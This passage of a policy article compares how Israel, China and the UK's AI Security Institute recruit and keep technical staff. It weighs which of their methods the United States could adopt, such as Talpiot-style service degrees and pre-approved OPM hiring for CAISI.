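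Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute should depend less on early access. They recommend that it help set standards for British testing companies and do more research on verification, without overstretching its technical staff. That would give it useful work during the next interruption, though much of its influence comes from seeing models before almost anyone else. Parliament could require testing before a model goes on sale in Britain, but that would not help if the US government told the developer to stay away. The institute's best protection may be that it finds weaknesses developers want to fix.

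### What other countries could copy

| | Israel | China | United Kingdom (AI Security Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of talent | Conscripts tested at school; reservists from industry | Companies, universities, army civilian posts | Frontier developers, academia, intelligence agencies |
| Pay | Small allowance for conscripts | No reliable figures for AI staff | Up to £145,000 below senior leaders |
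| Length of service | About 2–3 years; 9 or more for Talpiot | Not public for AI staff | 24 months in one published senior case |
| Access to frontier models | Through foreign suppliers, who can withdraw it | Domestic and open-weight models | Early but voluntary; interrupted twice in 2026 |
| Known failure | Dismissed warnings before October 7, 2023 | Too few people who know both combat and AI | No power to compel access; little spread to the Ministry of Defence |

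A country without conscription can't test every 17-year-old, but it can copy Talpiot's offer of a free, prestigious degree in return for six years of technical work. The United States already has military academies and scholarships that come with a service obligation, so it would mainly have to promise that graduates spend those years in technical jobs. Matching Talpiot in proportion to population would mean about 1,700 places a year, so a pilot of 50 would be a modest start. The reserve link is easier to copy. Israel can call up people who already know their unit and its secrets, while the four executives who started in the Army's Detachment 201 had to learn both.

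Of the three countries' methods, China's depends most on its political system. The US government spent much of 2026 in court because it tried to make Anthropic accept any lawful use of Claude. Democracies could still adopt civilian specialist posts like the PLA's, and many already have something similar.

Britain's hiring method would be the simplest to adopt in Washington. OPM could approve a class of frontier AI jobs and an interview process in advance, let CAISI fill up to 50 of them, and publish the senior appointments. But in Britain one regulator and one ministry could settle the matter, and successive prime ministers wanted the institute to succeed. In the United States, an agency would need agreement from OPM, its own department, the White House and perhaps Congress. They would also have to keep agreeing after the first hires arrived, and Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI almost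 as soon as he got it.
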